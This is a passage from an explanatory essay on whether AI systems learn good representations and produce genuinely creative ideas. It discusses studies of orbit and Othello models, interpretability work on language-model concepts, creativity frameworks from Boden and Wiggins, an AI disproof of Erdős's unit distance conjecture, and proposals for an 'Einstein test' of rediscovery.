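F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned something like this, it should have needed little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

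They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions gave Newton's law every time.

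A network that represents the board in the game Othello should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same position, and differently if they lead to different ones. Vafa and colleagues retrained networks on many small made-up tasks that depended only on the position, and scored both properties from 0 to 1. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on treating the same position alike and 0.62 on telling positions apart. The same network without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the games had therefore improved neither score, although about 90% of the trained network's top predictions were legal moves.

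The researchers' explanation is that the networks group positions by which moves are legal next. Two different positions can allow the same moves, and distinguishing between them does little to help a network that only has to predict a move. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This is roughly what one should expect, since training favors representations that improve performance on the task. Training a network to predict orbits does not reward representing force if some other calculation gives the same positions.

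### The disagreement over the orbit study

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, much as a language model has a token for each common word. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any other two. The network has to learn which bins are neighbours before it can calculate a distance or a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86.

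In smaller experiments with simple waves, they measured how this improves with data. For *D* training tokens and *V* bins, the error was approximately:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, making the bins ten times finer requires about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Plain numbers avoid the problem because they are already ordered. Vafa and colleagues had tried plain numbers and found that they worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors were building up from one prediction to the next. Adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, and their networks then predicted orbits better with plain numbers than with bins.

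Even so, Newton's law did not appear. A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the results reversed, to about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The paper describes the first network as Keplerian and the second as Newtonian.

Some simple algebra makes the second result less surprising. If the time between observations is short, then:

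next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network given only two positions has little left to calculate except the acceleration, which in these simulations amounts to the force.

The choice of two positions also came from people who knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two. This hint is much smaller than the one BACON received, but of the same kind. Training the network to predict better would hardly have led to that choice, because networks given more positions made smaller errors. Fitting an ellipse to many noisy points is more reliable than calculating a force from two. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian network would cope with situations unlike its training data.

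The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues showed that one can read the force from the network's internal activity, but not that the network would apply it to a new task, and they used a simpler set-up with one time interval instead of two. Their results still refute any general claim that transformers cannot represent Newtonian forces. In their experiments, whether a network represented the force depended heavily on how it received its data.

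### Two networks that draw the same skull

A representation can also contain the right information in a form that is hard to build on. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call such representations "fractured" and "entangled". In a fractured representation, separate pieces do the same job in different contexts, as when a program has one way of adding apples and another of adding bricks. In an entangled one, things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the trees behind them. Their ideal representation has one version of each ability and no such interference.

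Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that produce visually identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and gives its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole image. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose which ones to breed from. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network of the same shape to copy the picture, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error.

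The two networks had little in common internally. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves of the skull came from the same calculations, and separate parts handled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, the two halves became symmetric only at the final layer, and changing any weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Looking at the copy's activity along other axes did not reveal a hidden structure.

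Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning made the difference. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetric long before they looked like a face, so every later feature could build on that symmetry. The copy was trained directly on the finished picture. An earlier experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, one of Kumar's co-authors, supports this explanation. It used Picbreeder's breeding algorithm to reach fixed target pictures without human choices, and produced networks more bloated than the originals. Aiming at a fixed target may therefore matter more than using gradient descent.

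A network that reproduces one image of a skull is very different from a language model, though. Kumar and colleagues offer a few signs of fracture in large models. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly three times out of three, but got the same sum wrong three times out of three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake. They reply that a newer model might have covered more cases without repairing the underlying fracture, just as the network that copied the skull gets every pixel right despite being fractured inside. That is possible, but it means that better behaviour cannot count against the hypothesis, and so far they have looked inside only very small networks. They also accept that a network trained on many skulls might learn symmetry.

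Kumar and colleagues' clearest prediction is that fractured representations will do the most harm at the edge of human knowledge, where examples are scarce. The Erdős results are at least some evidence against a strong version of this prediction. GPT-6 Astra proved a conjecture that had been open since 1962, so either its representations are less fractured than Kumar and colleagues fear or fracture does less damage than they predict. A weaker version, in which fracture makes discoveries rarer and harder to make, fits both Astra's many failed attempts and its few successes.

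### Concepts that a language model can put into words

The best evidence from inside a large model comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. At each layer, a model's working state is a long list of numbers, *h*. They calculated how a small change in that state affects the state at the final layer, from which the model's next word comes, and averaged over 1,000 texts:

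J = average of (change in final *h* / change in *h* at this layer)

Combining J with the model's vocabulary gives each word a direction in the list of numbers that makes up the model's state. Moving the state in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. Averaging is meant to remove effects peculiar to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of effects like J. It typically finds no more than about 25 of these directions in serious use at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity.

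That small part matters a great deal for reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, random swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

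They also checked whether the rest of the model's activity could do the same job. They used another method to find the representation of each intermediate concept, then split it into the part the lens picks out and the remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer on 61% of trials, though it held only about 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the lens part at later layers.

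Gurnee and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on fracture. They swapped "France" for "China" in the same way for every question, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A single change could not have affected all these answers if the model had a separate representation of France for each kind of question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. Many different operations therefore seem to read from one shared representation of a concept, much as Kumar and colleagues would want. But even the stronger swaps worked only about half the time. The success rate was lowest for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other form.

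Some abilities did not depend on this shared store. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the store, it named a French author when asked for one who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently uses the passage's language in two separate ways, one for naming an author and another for continuing the text. This looks like a mild form of fracture, though it may be an efficient one. People also speak their own language without thinking about which language it is.

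These results also bear on the two supposed limits. Nobody designed the narrow store of concepts, so a bottleneck of roughly the kind Lawrence finds important can arise in a machine through training. The lens provides little evidence about the abstraction barrier, because it has a direction only for words or word-parts in the model's vocabulary and would miss a concept for which people have no word. Most of a model's activity lies outside what the lens picks out, and any concepts new to humans could be there.

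Anthropic tested its own models with its own method, so it matters whether others get the same results. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, and on Ouro and Huginn, two looped models, which pass information through the same layers several times. They found the shared store in both looped models too, but it behaved differently in each. Ouro rebuilt the concepts from scratch in every loop, so a change lasted only if the researchers repeated it in each remaining loop. In Huginn, concepts carried over from loop to loop. Huginn could name a concept it had computed itself in 98% of cases, but it never named one that the researchers had inserted (0 of 97 attempts).

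Wang and Reid also found that the method can easily mislead. Ouro's first three loops seemed to contain only punctuation when read through a lens aimed at the end of the whole computation, but a lens aimed at the end of each loop showed the missing concepts from the second loop onwards. Two other findings, from a simpler way of reading the lens, disappeared when Wang and Reid measured them more carefully.

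## Producing new ideas: kinds of creativity and what machines have shown

A good representation makes some ideas easy to find, but a machine still has to find them. New ideas also differ in how far they depart from old ones. In her 1998 paper, Boden sorted new ideas by how people or programs arrive at them.

*Combinational* creativity combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image or an analogy. *Exploratory* creativity searches an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, for things that the style allows but nobody has yet produced. *Transformational* creativity changes, drops or adds a basic rule of the space, so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

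New combinations are easy to produce. Williamson (2026) notes in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that Google could find no page on the internet with the words "tickled an echidna". The hard part is making a combination apt. Boden's example is Jape, a program that made punning riddles, such as "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." Children generally found jokes written by people funnier, but the difference disappeared once Jape's programmer left out the riddles from its weakest patterns. Jape did this well only because it was limited to nine sentence forms and a narrow definition of a joke.

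Exploration can produce small or large surprises. Two researchers wrote a set of rules that generates all of Frank Lloyd Wright's "Prairie" houses, along with new ones that experts recognise as being in the same style. Moving a balcony changes little else in such a house, but moving a fireplace changes the whole plan because many later decisions depend on it. Boden accepts that the line between adjusting a space and transforming it is partly a matter of judgement. She says most scientists and artists make a respectable living by exploration, though the people in the history books are more often there for a transformation.

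Boden also separates ideas new to the mind that has them ("P-creative", for psychological) from ideas new to history ("H-creative"). A child who works out alone that two odd numbers always add up to an even number has had a P-creative idea. She thought AI researchers should aim for P-creativity, since historical novelty would sometimes follow. With a language model, P-creativity is often harder to establish than H-creativity. Experts can search the literature to see whether anyone has published an idea, but they can seldom tell whether the model worked it out or pieced it together from partly memorized sources.

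### Wiggins's three sets of rules

Boden did not say exactly what a conceptual space is, or what separates exploring it from changing it. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, supplied definitions. He starts from a universe U that contains every possible concept, including unfinished ones, and describes a creative system by three sets of rules:

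- R decides which concepts belong to the space. The conceptual space C is the set of all concepts in U that R accepts.
- T is the technique for searching. It takes the concepts the system has considered so far and produces the ones to consider next.
- E gives each concept a value.

An expert organist and a struggling student may both harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach. They share R, the rules of the style, but the organist has a much better T.

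Let Reach(T) be everything the system could ever produce by starting with no ideas and applying T repeatedly. Its worthwhile discoveries are the members of Reach(T) that are valuable under E. Reach(T) may not cover all of C, so an idea can be legitimate in a field and still be out of reach for everyone working there. A better technique would make it available without changing the rules of the field. Wiggins calls a change of technique a T-transformation and a change to the rules of the field an R-transformation. Boden had only the R-transformation in mind.

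Wiggins separates R from T and concludes that the product alone gives no reason to rank transformation above exploration. Changing the rules of a field might admit only a single dull concept, while exploring within the existing rules might lead to one that is extremely hard to reach.

### The example of non-Euclidean geometry

Let U contain all statements about points and lines, and let R select those that follow from Euclid's five postulates. The fifth postulate is equivalent to saying that, for any line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the original line. T consists of the usual methods of proof, and E ranks theorems higher if they are true of real space.

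In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's fifth postulate by assuming that it was false and looking for a contradiction. He derived a long series of strange theorems, including that the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. He never found a genuine contradiction, but he rejected the theorems anyway as repugnant to the nature of straight lines. Wiggins calls this situation "aberration". Saccheri's search method (T) had taken him outside his conceptual space (C), and he used his evaluation rules (E) to reject what he found there.

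About a century later, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently kept such theorems and treated them as a geometry in their own right. They replaced the fifth postulate with one that allows more than one parallel, which is an R-transformation. A triangle with three angles of 50 degrees is impossible in Euclid's geometry. In the new one, it has a definite area:

area = k² × (π − sum of the angles in radians)

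With the constant k set to 1, this triangle has an area of about 0.52.

The standards had to change as well. Eugenio Beltrami showed in 1868 that the new geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, and mathematicians gradually came to value a geometry for its consistency and its consequences, even if it didn't describe the space around them. Boden foresaw that old standards would not fully fit what new rules produce. This difficulty doesn't always arise, though. August Kekulé broke the rule that carbon atoms form chains when he proposed that those in benzene form a ring, but, as Wiggins notes, chemists could judge his proposal like any other, by whether it explained the data.

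### Transformation as a search over rules

Wiggins's main result is that transformation is a kind of exploration. People can write the rules in R and T in some language, so the possible sets of rules form a new universe, which a system can search with a second technique and a second standard of value. In the simplest case, the second standard accepts a new set of rules if that set makes at least one new and valuable concept available.

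In geometry, a program could have run this search by denying each of Euclid's postulates in turn, which gives only five candidates. One of them is the starting point for Lobachevsky's geometry, which mathematicians took about 2,100 years to reach. Saccheri and others had started from the same denial before Lobachevsky, but mathematicians lacked a reason to take the results seriously.

Euclid's rules were unusually easy to identify because he wrote them down. Most fields have no complete list of their rules, and the most restrictive assumptions may be ones nobody has noticed. Wiggins therefore argues that a creator must in some sense be aware of its own rules to transform them. Otherwise it can only break them by accident, which he calls "serendipitous" creativity.

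### Is transformation the mark of a superintelligence?

The physicist David Deutsch has made perhaps the best-known case that one kind of new idea, the explanation, is what matters in intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argued that people are special because they create explanatory knowledge, meaning accounts of what exists and how it works. A good explanation is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but a different god with a different grievance would have explained it just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is much harder to vary. It implies that the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter, and nobody can remove that consequence without ruining the rest of the explanation.

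Deutsch holds that observations never imply an explanation, so somebody has to guess it and then criticise the guess. On this view, a program that only learns patterns from data lacks this essential process, however accurate it becomes. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law is a fair illustration of this.

However, Deutsch's view gives little support to the idea that creating explanations is the mark of a *super*intelligence. He thinks it is the mark of general intelligence, and that there is no higher kind of intelligence. People already have this ability in full, in his view, and a machine that had it too could surpass them only in speed and memory.

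Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, also argue that intelligence in general requires creativity, because it has to cope with situations that nobody anticipated, where matching patterns from past experience fails. They add an argument from Kenneth Stanley, one of the researchers behind the two skull networks, who believes that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely look like the goal. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site, and someone trying to build the world's largest video library might not have started there. A machine that pursues only what brings it visibly closer to its goal would miss such steps.

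Connecting this to superintelligence requires a standard like that of Genewein and colleagues, under which the machine must beat tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Groups like that sometimes change the basic concepts of their field, so a machine confined to the old concepts would probably lose to them on some problems. For those problems at least, transformation is required in practice, though not by definition.

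Wiggins's result suggests that a machine would need no special faculty for this, only the ability to search among sets of rules as well as within them. That seems right, but searching among sets of rules takes a lot of computation, because judging each set requires exploring the space it opens up, which can take an entire search of its own. Lobachevsky and Bolyai had to develop much of their geometry before anyone could see that it was worth having.

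Some writers require more than this. The psychologist Mark Runco calls AI output "pseudo-creativity" because the systems neither find their own problems nor care about solving them. Budd and Scarfe, who discuss his view, doubt that reasoning needs all the features of human creativity. They compare his complaint to denying that a jet flies because it doesn't fly like an albatross. Like Runco, Zeng denies that novel output is enough, and requires a machine to notice what is wrong with a situation, intervene and learn from the consequences. These may be good conditions for calling a machine creative, but they concern its process rather than its results.

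### Move 37

The most famous candidate for machine creativity is a move in Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. One commentator at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search and its estimates of who was winning favoured the move, and it won the game.

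If R consists of the rules of Go, this was exploration. The move had always been legal, but human players' T almost never led to it. If R also includes the professional consensus about good style, then AlphaGo broke a rule, and players who later took up such moves changed the space. Both descriptions are reasonable. But AlphaGo had no representation of the consensus as a rule it might reject, so by Wiggins's test of awareness this was not a true transformation.

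Go is also a closed game with a definite winner, so the program started with both a problem and a standard of success. For a decade after Move 37, people could fairly object that research is not a closed game of this kind.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested whether language models can produce new research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 specialists in language processing to write proposals for new projects and had a system built on a language model do the same. Seventy-nine specialists scored the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. The machine's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, but the machine's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

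A proposal can sound original because it ignores the reasons nobody has carried it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 specialists to carry out randomly assigned proposals. Each specialist spent more than 100 hours on the work, and reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores fell more for the machine's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the machine's early lead disappeared.

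The proposals mostly recombined or varied known methods, so they test combinational and exploratory creativity. The comparison is a good reason to be careful about judging ideas from written proposals alone, but the machine's proposals came from a 2024 model, and later models may do better.

The system in the first study also repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it generated on one topic, only about 200 were distinct. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found the same repetition across models in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest compared time to a weaver.

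Williamson's account of how engineers build these models suggests where the sameness might come from. In the first stage of training, engineers adjust a model to make real text more probable, by reducing its loss:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

A model that predicted text perfectly would be as varied as its source, because it would give every continuation the probability it has in real text. So prediction alone does not explain why the answers are so similar. A more likely cause is later training, which steers a model towards answers that people prefer, and different companies may steer their models in similar directions. If so, the similarity comes partly from how companies now train models and need not be permanent.

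Williamson also rejects the idea that predicting text can only be shuffling words. His example is a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook with one symbol hidden. A reader who understands the proof can be almost certain of the symbol, while one who knows only which symbols are common has to guess. Some predictions therefore require more understanding than others.

Similarity between models' ideas matters most for historical novelty. If a thousand copies of a model, or ten rival models, all produce the same idea, they have contributed only one idea. A research community gets much of its strength from people who disagree about what to try.

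### The unit distance problem

Mathematical results from 2026 are much stronger evidence than any of this. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model not designed specifically for mathematics.

The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. For large *n*, Erdős used a square grid and chose the spacing so that many different steps had length 1. With a spacing of 1/√65, a step of 1 across and 8 up has length 1, because 1² + 8² = 65. So does a step of 4 across and 7 up. Counting all directions, each point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance 1. Larger grids allow better choices than 65,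 which gives:

number of pairs ≥ n^(1 + c / log log n), for some constant c

The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement. The model found arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however large the set.

One can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many larger number systems of this kind and measure their size by degree. Erdős in effect let the grid grow within a fixed number system, whereas the model kept the region fixed and let the degree of the number system grow. A system of high degree resembles a grid in many dimensions, which one can project onto the plane.

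Suppose that raising the degree by two multiplies the number of unit pairs by A and the number of points by B. After *f* such increases, there are roughly A^f pairs and B^f points, so:

exponent = log(A^f) / log(B^f) = log A / log B

This doesn't depend on *f*. If B is 100 and A is 110, the exponent is about 1.02 for sets of any size. The hard part is finding number systems in which A stays larger than B. Theorems from the 1960s provide them, though the margin is tiny. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which the exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The result matters because it settles the question, not because of any set of points that someone could draw.

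### Nine mathematicians on how original it was

Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians in all, checked the argument and then each gave their opinion of it. Noga Alon calls it an outstanding achievement and says many excellent people had tried the problem and failed. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals.

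They differ over how large the new idea was. Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the answer was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. He says that to find it, a person would have needed the willingness to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, and persist with other number systems, as well as enough knowledge of a distant part of number theory. Few people had all of these. He also thinks some geometers will be disappointed, because the proof contains no powerful new geometric tool.

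Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one, but she adds that nobody had any reason to do so. Jacob Tsimerman's experience is some evidence against her view. He had looked for a counterexample using number systems and had thought of raising the degree, but he found the prospect "very scary" and got nowhere. Will Sawin explains why the route looked unpromising. It seems natural to keep the number system fixed, but then every system gives the same bound that Erdős already had, so nothing suggests that changing it would help.

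Gowers suggests a way to measure such things. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints, and let *k* be the number of bits needed to write them down and *t* the time the expert then takes to complete the proof. The difficulty is roughly:

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible hints. A ten-bit hint saves about a thousand attempts, and a 40-bit hint about a trillion. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. It is one bit long but worth more than that, since hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. A later hint would be to try number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the whole series of hints is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought surprising new tools into geometry, would have needed a much longer series.

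In Wiggins's terms, this was a T-transformation, because every arrangement of points was always allowed and neither the question nor the rules of proof changed. Mathematicians' usual methods rarely led to the right arrangements, because they mostly tried to prove the conjecture and kept the number system fixed. The proof is also combinational, since it joins geometry to a remote part of number theory. It was new to history, but it is less clear whether it was new to the model. Wood points out that closely related ideas were already in the literature and that the model's paper did not properly cite them. One would assume that a human author who left them out didn't know of them, but a model may have encountered them in training.

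A second system later reached much the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports a run on the problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward its partial results and failed attempts, and it produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. The paper calls the rediscovery independent, although the people who set up the run already knew that the conjecture was false. If it was independent, more than one company's model could reach the idea. The construction may be the natural solution for anyone with enough patience and knowledge, or this may be another case of different models producing similar ideas.

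### Hundreds of manuscripts and the question of credit

OpenAI has also claimed a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a "finite-time blowup proof" for the forced version of the problem. Such a proof shows that when an outside force pushes a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, the equations can break down after a finite time. Genewein and colleagues give this result, and the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, as examples of work that AI can do today only at great expense.

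Some of these results are more secure than others. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, so people need only confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Specialists have to check the argument itself in the others. Genewein and colleagues cite only OpenAI for the Navier–Stokes proof, so for now it is best treated as the company's claim. Nine outside mathematicians supported the unit distance proof from the day it was announced.

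Like the unit distance proof, the Navier–Stokes result, if it holds up, answers a question that people had already asked, in terms they had already defined. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that AI has produced its best independent mathematics by working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. He also notes that famous problems in his own field usually need new theory, and that AI had so far had little effect there. But a proof can contain a new concept even if the question is old, and specialists may need years to find out whether any of the manuscripts does. Gowers guesses that AI will soon also be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

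In the laboratory sciences, it can be hard to say whose idea a discovery was. Suppose biologists have studied an unfamiliar enzyme for years and share their findings with a model, which then works out what the enzyme does. The model may only have added a useful inference to their discovery, which would be combinational creativity at most. Even if it had found the enzyme without their help, that would be exploration, because a new enzyme extends what biologists know without changing their idea of what an enzyme is.

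### Working outside a familiar framework

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, argues that all AI research so far has been limited to frameworks supplied by people, whether the systems carry out procedures, propose hypotheses or solve hard problems such as the unit distance problem. He therefore tested whether models could build a theory for a world with different physics.

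He gave each model 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. The model had to work out the rules behind them, restate the rules so that someone else could use them, predict what would happen in new situations, and finally look for mistakes in its own work. In the first world, force equals mass times *speed*, so a steady push keeps an object moving at a steady speed, whereas in real physics the object would keep speeding up. The second world followed Aristotle's mechanics. The third, "Decay World", had unfamiliar laws in four areas.

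Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together made 15 attempts at each world. They passed 6 times in the first, 6 times in Aristotle's and never in Decay World. In Decay World, they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When a model reviewed its own work, it missed the errors it had made at least two-thirds of the time.

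In Wiggins's terms, the models could state a new R, but their T still belonged to the old R. Saccheri similarly derived the theorems of a new geometry while still thinking about straight lines as Euclid did. The result may not hold for newer models. Zhang's test is also easier than a real scientific revolution in one respect, because its observations plainly don't fit ordinary physics, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that a theory that worked almost perfectly was wrong.

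## Testing for genius by rediscovery: the Einstein test

The Einstein test is one way to find out whether a machine could do what Einstein did. Examiners give an AI only what people knew before a great discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. They withhold later knowledge because it would make the result hard to interpret. A modern language model has read thousands of explanations of relativity, so its ability to explain the theory is little evidence that it could have had the idea.

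Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) set out a detailed protocol in *The Einstein Test* as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. They argue that the ability to produce "creative and disruptive insights" should count as an important feature of superintelligence. The concepts behind such an insight appear in no earlier writing, and they change human affairs afterwards. This is close to transformational creativity, though the insight may be the work of many people over decades, as quantum mechanics was. Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries made by luck, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search.

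The test has six steps:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it. A committee checks that the training does not favour a particular answer.
2. Only then does the committee reveal which discovery it has chosen. The developers may not tune the system for it.
3. The committee supplies all the data from before the discovery and nothing from after it. It may add simulated sights and sounds, since human discoverers also learned from their senses.
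4. The system trains on this data and can return to it later.
5. The committee asks questions that were open at the time. Historians of science help to word them so that they don't presuppose the answer, or even imply that there is one.
6. A separate team supplies the results of any experiment the system asks for, provided that people could have done it then. The system may invent new apparatus, but the team can refuse experiments that would have cost far more than the original discovery.

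The test ends when the system produces an answer or stops without one. The system passes if its ideas are formally equivalent to the original ones or include them. Benrimoh and colleagues begin with physics and mathematics because examiners in those fields can check whether two theories are equivalent.

### Two difficulties with the 1905 example

Their main example is special relativity, and it shows how hard it would be to judge the machine's answer and to word the questions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths. They hoped to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found nothing. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect:

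length in motion = length at rest × √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. The Earth orbits the sun at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the shrinkage is about one part in 200 million. Einstein's theory contains the same formula, but he derived it from two general principles and did not need an ether.

By 1904 Lorentz had most of the equations. A machine that finished his work could produce a theory that matched every prediction of special relativity but kept the ether and a single true time for the whole universe. The mathematics would be formally equivalent to Einstein's, but people admire Einstein mainly for his new interpretation of the mathematics. A committee would have to decide beforehand whether it was testing for the mathematics or the interpretation.

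The other difficulty is choosing questions that don't give away part of the answer. One question Benrimoh and colleagues suggest is how to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody measured time dilation until 1938, and in 1905 it was part of Einstein's answer. His paper opens with a different puzzle. When a magnet and a coil of wire move past each other, a current flows in the wire. Physicists explained the current differently depending on which one moved, although the current was the same.

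Even giving the machine that puzzle would be a hint. Suppose the physics of the time contained a thousand such oddities. Pointing out the right one would save the machine from trying the rest, so the hint would be worth about ten bits on the scale Gowers proposed for mathematical hints. A good part of Einstein's achievement may have been seeing that this oddity mattered.

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld published a shorter version with two more co-authors in 2026. They ask only whether AI can produce transformative science and no longer present the test as a sign of superintelligence. They also require the examiners to have new experiments carried out if the machine designs them, and they keep the question about time dilation.

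### General relativity as the target

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder target at an AI conference in New Delhi in February 2026. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he would train a machine on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity as curved space and time. He expects a system to pass within a decade. Mentat's *The Einstein test* reports that by May he was describing a version with a 1905 cutoff and special relativity as the target, and that he said current systems "clearly can't" do it.

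The 1911 cutoff would give the machine several of the ideas it needs. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. In 1908 Hermann Minkowski joined space and time into a single four-dimensional geometry. The machine would still have to realise that gravity curves this geometry, and find the equations for calculating by how much.

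General relativity does have one advantage as a target, which is that examiners can check it against numbers. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slightly with each orbit, and Newton's theory left part of the movement unexplained. Einstein's theory gives this extra angle, in radians per orbit:

extra angle = 6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the sun, a is half the long axis of Mercury's orbit and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. The result is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury makes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, or about an eightieth of a degree. Astronomers had measured this figure decades earlier. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that the theory gave this number without being adjusted to fit.

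Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that examiners might give partial credit for coming close to a measured quantity such as an orbit. But scoring on closeness alone can favor the wrong theory, as happens with Mercury's orbit. Einstein's unfinished theory of 1913 gave only 18 of the observed 43 arcseconds, while astronomers who blamed a hidden planet, Vulcan, could get exactly 43 by choosing a suitable mass for it. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein corrected his theory two years later.

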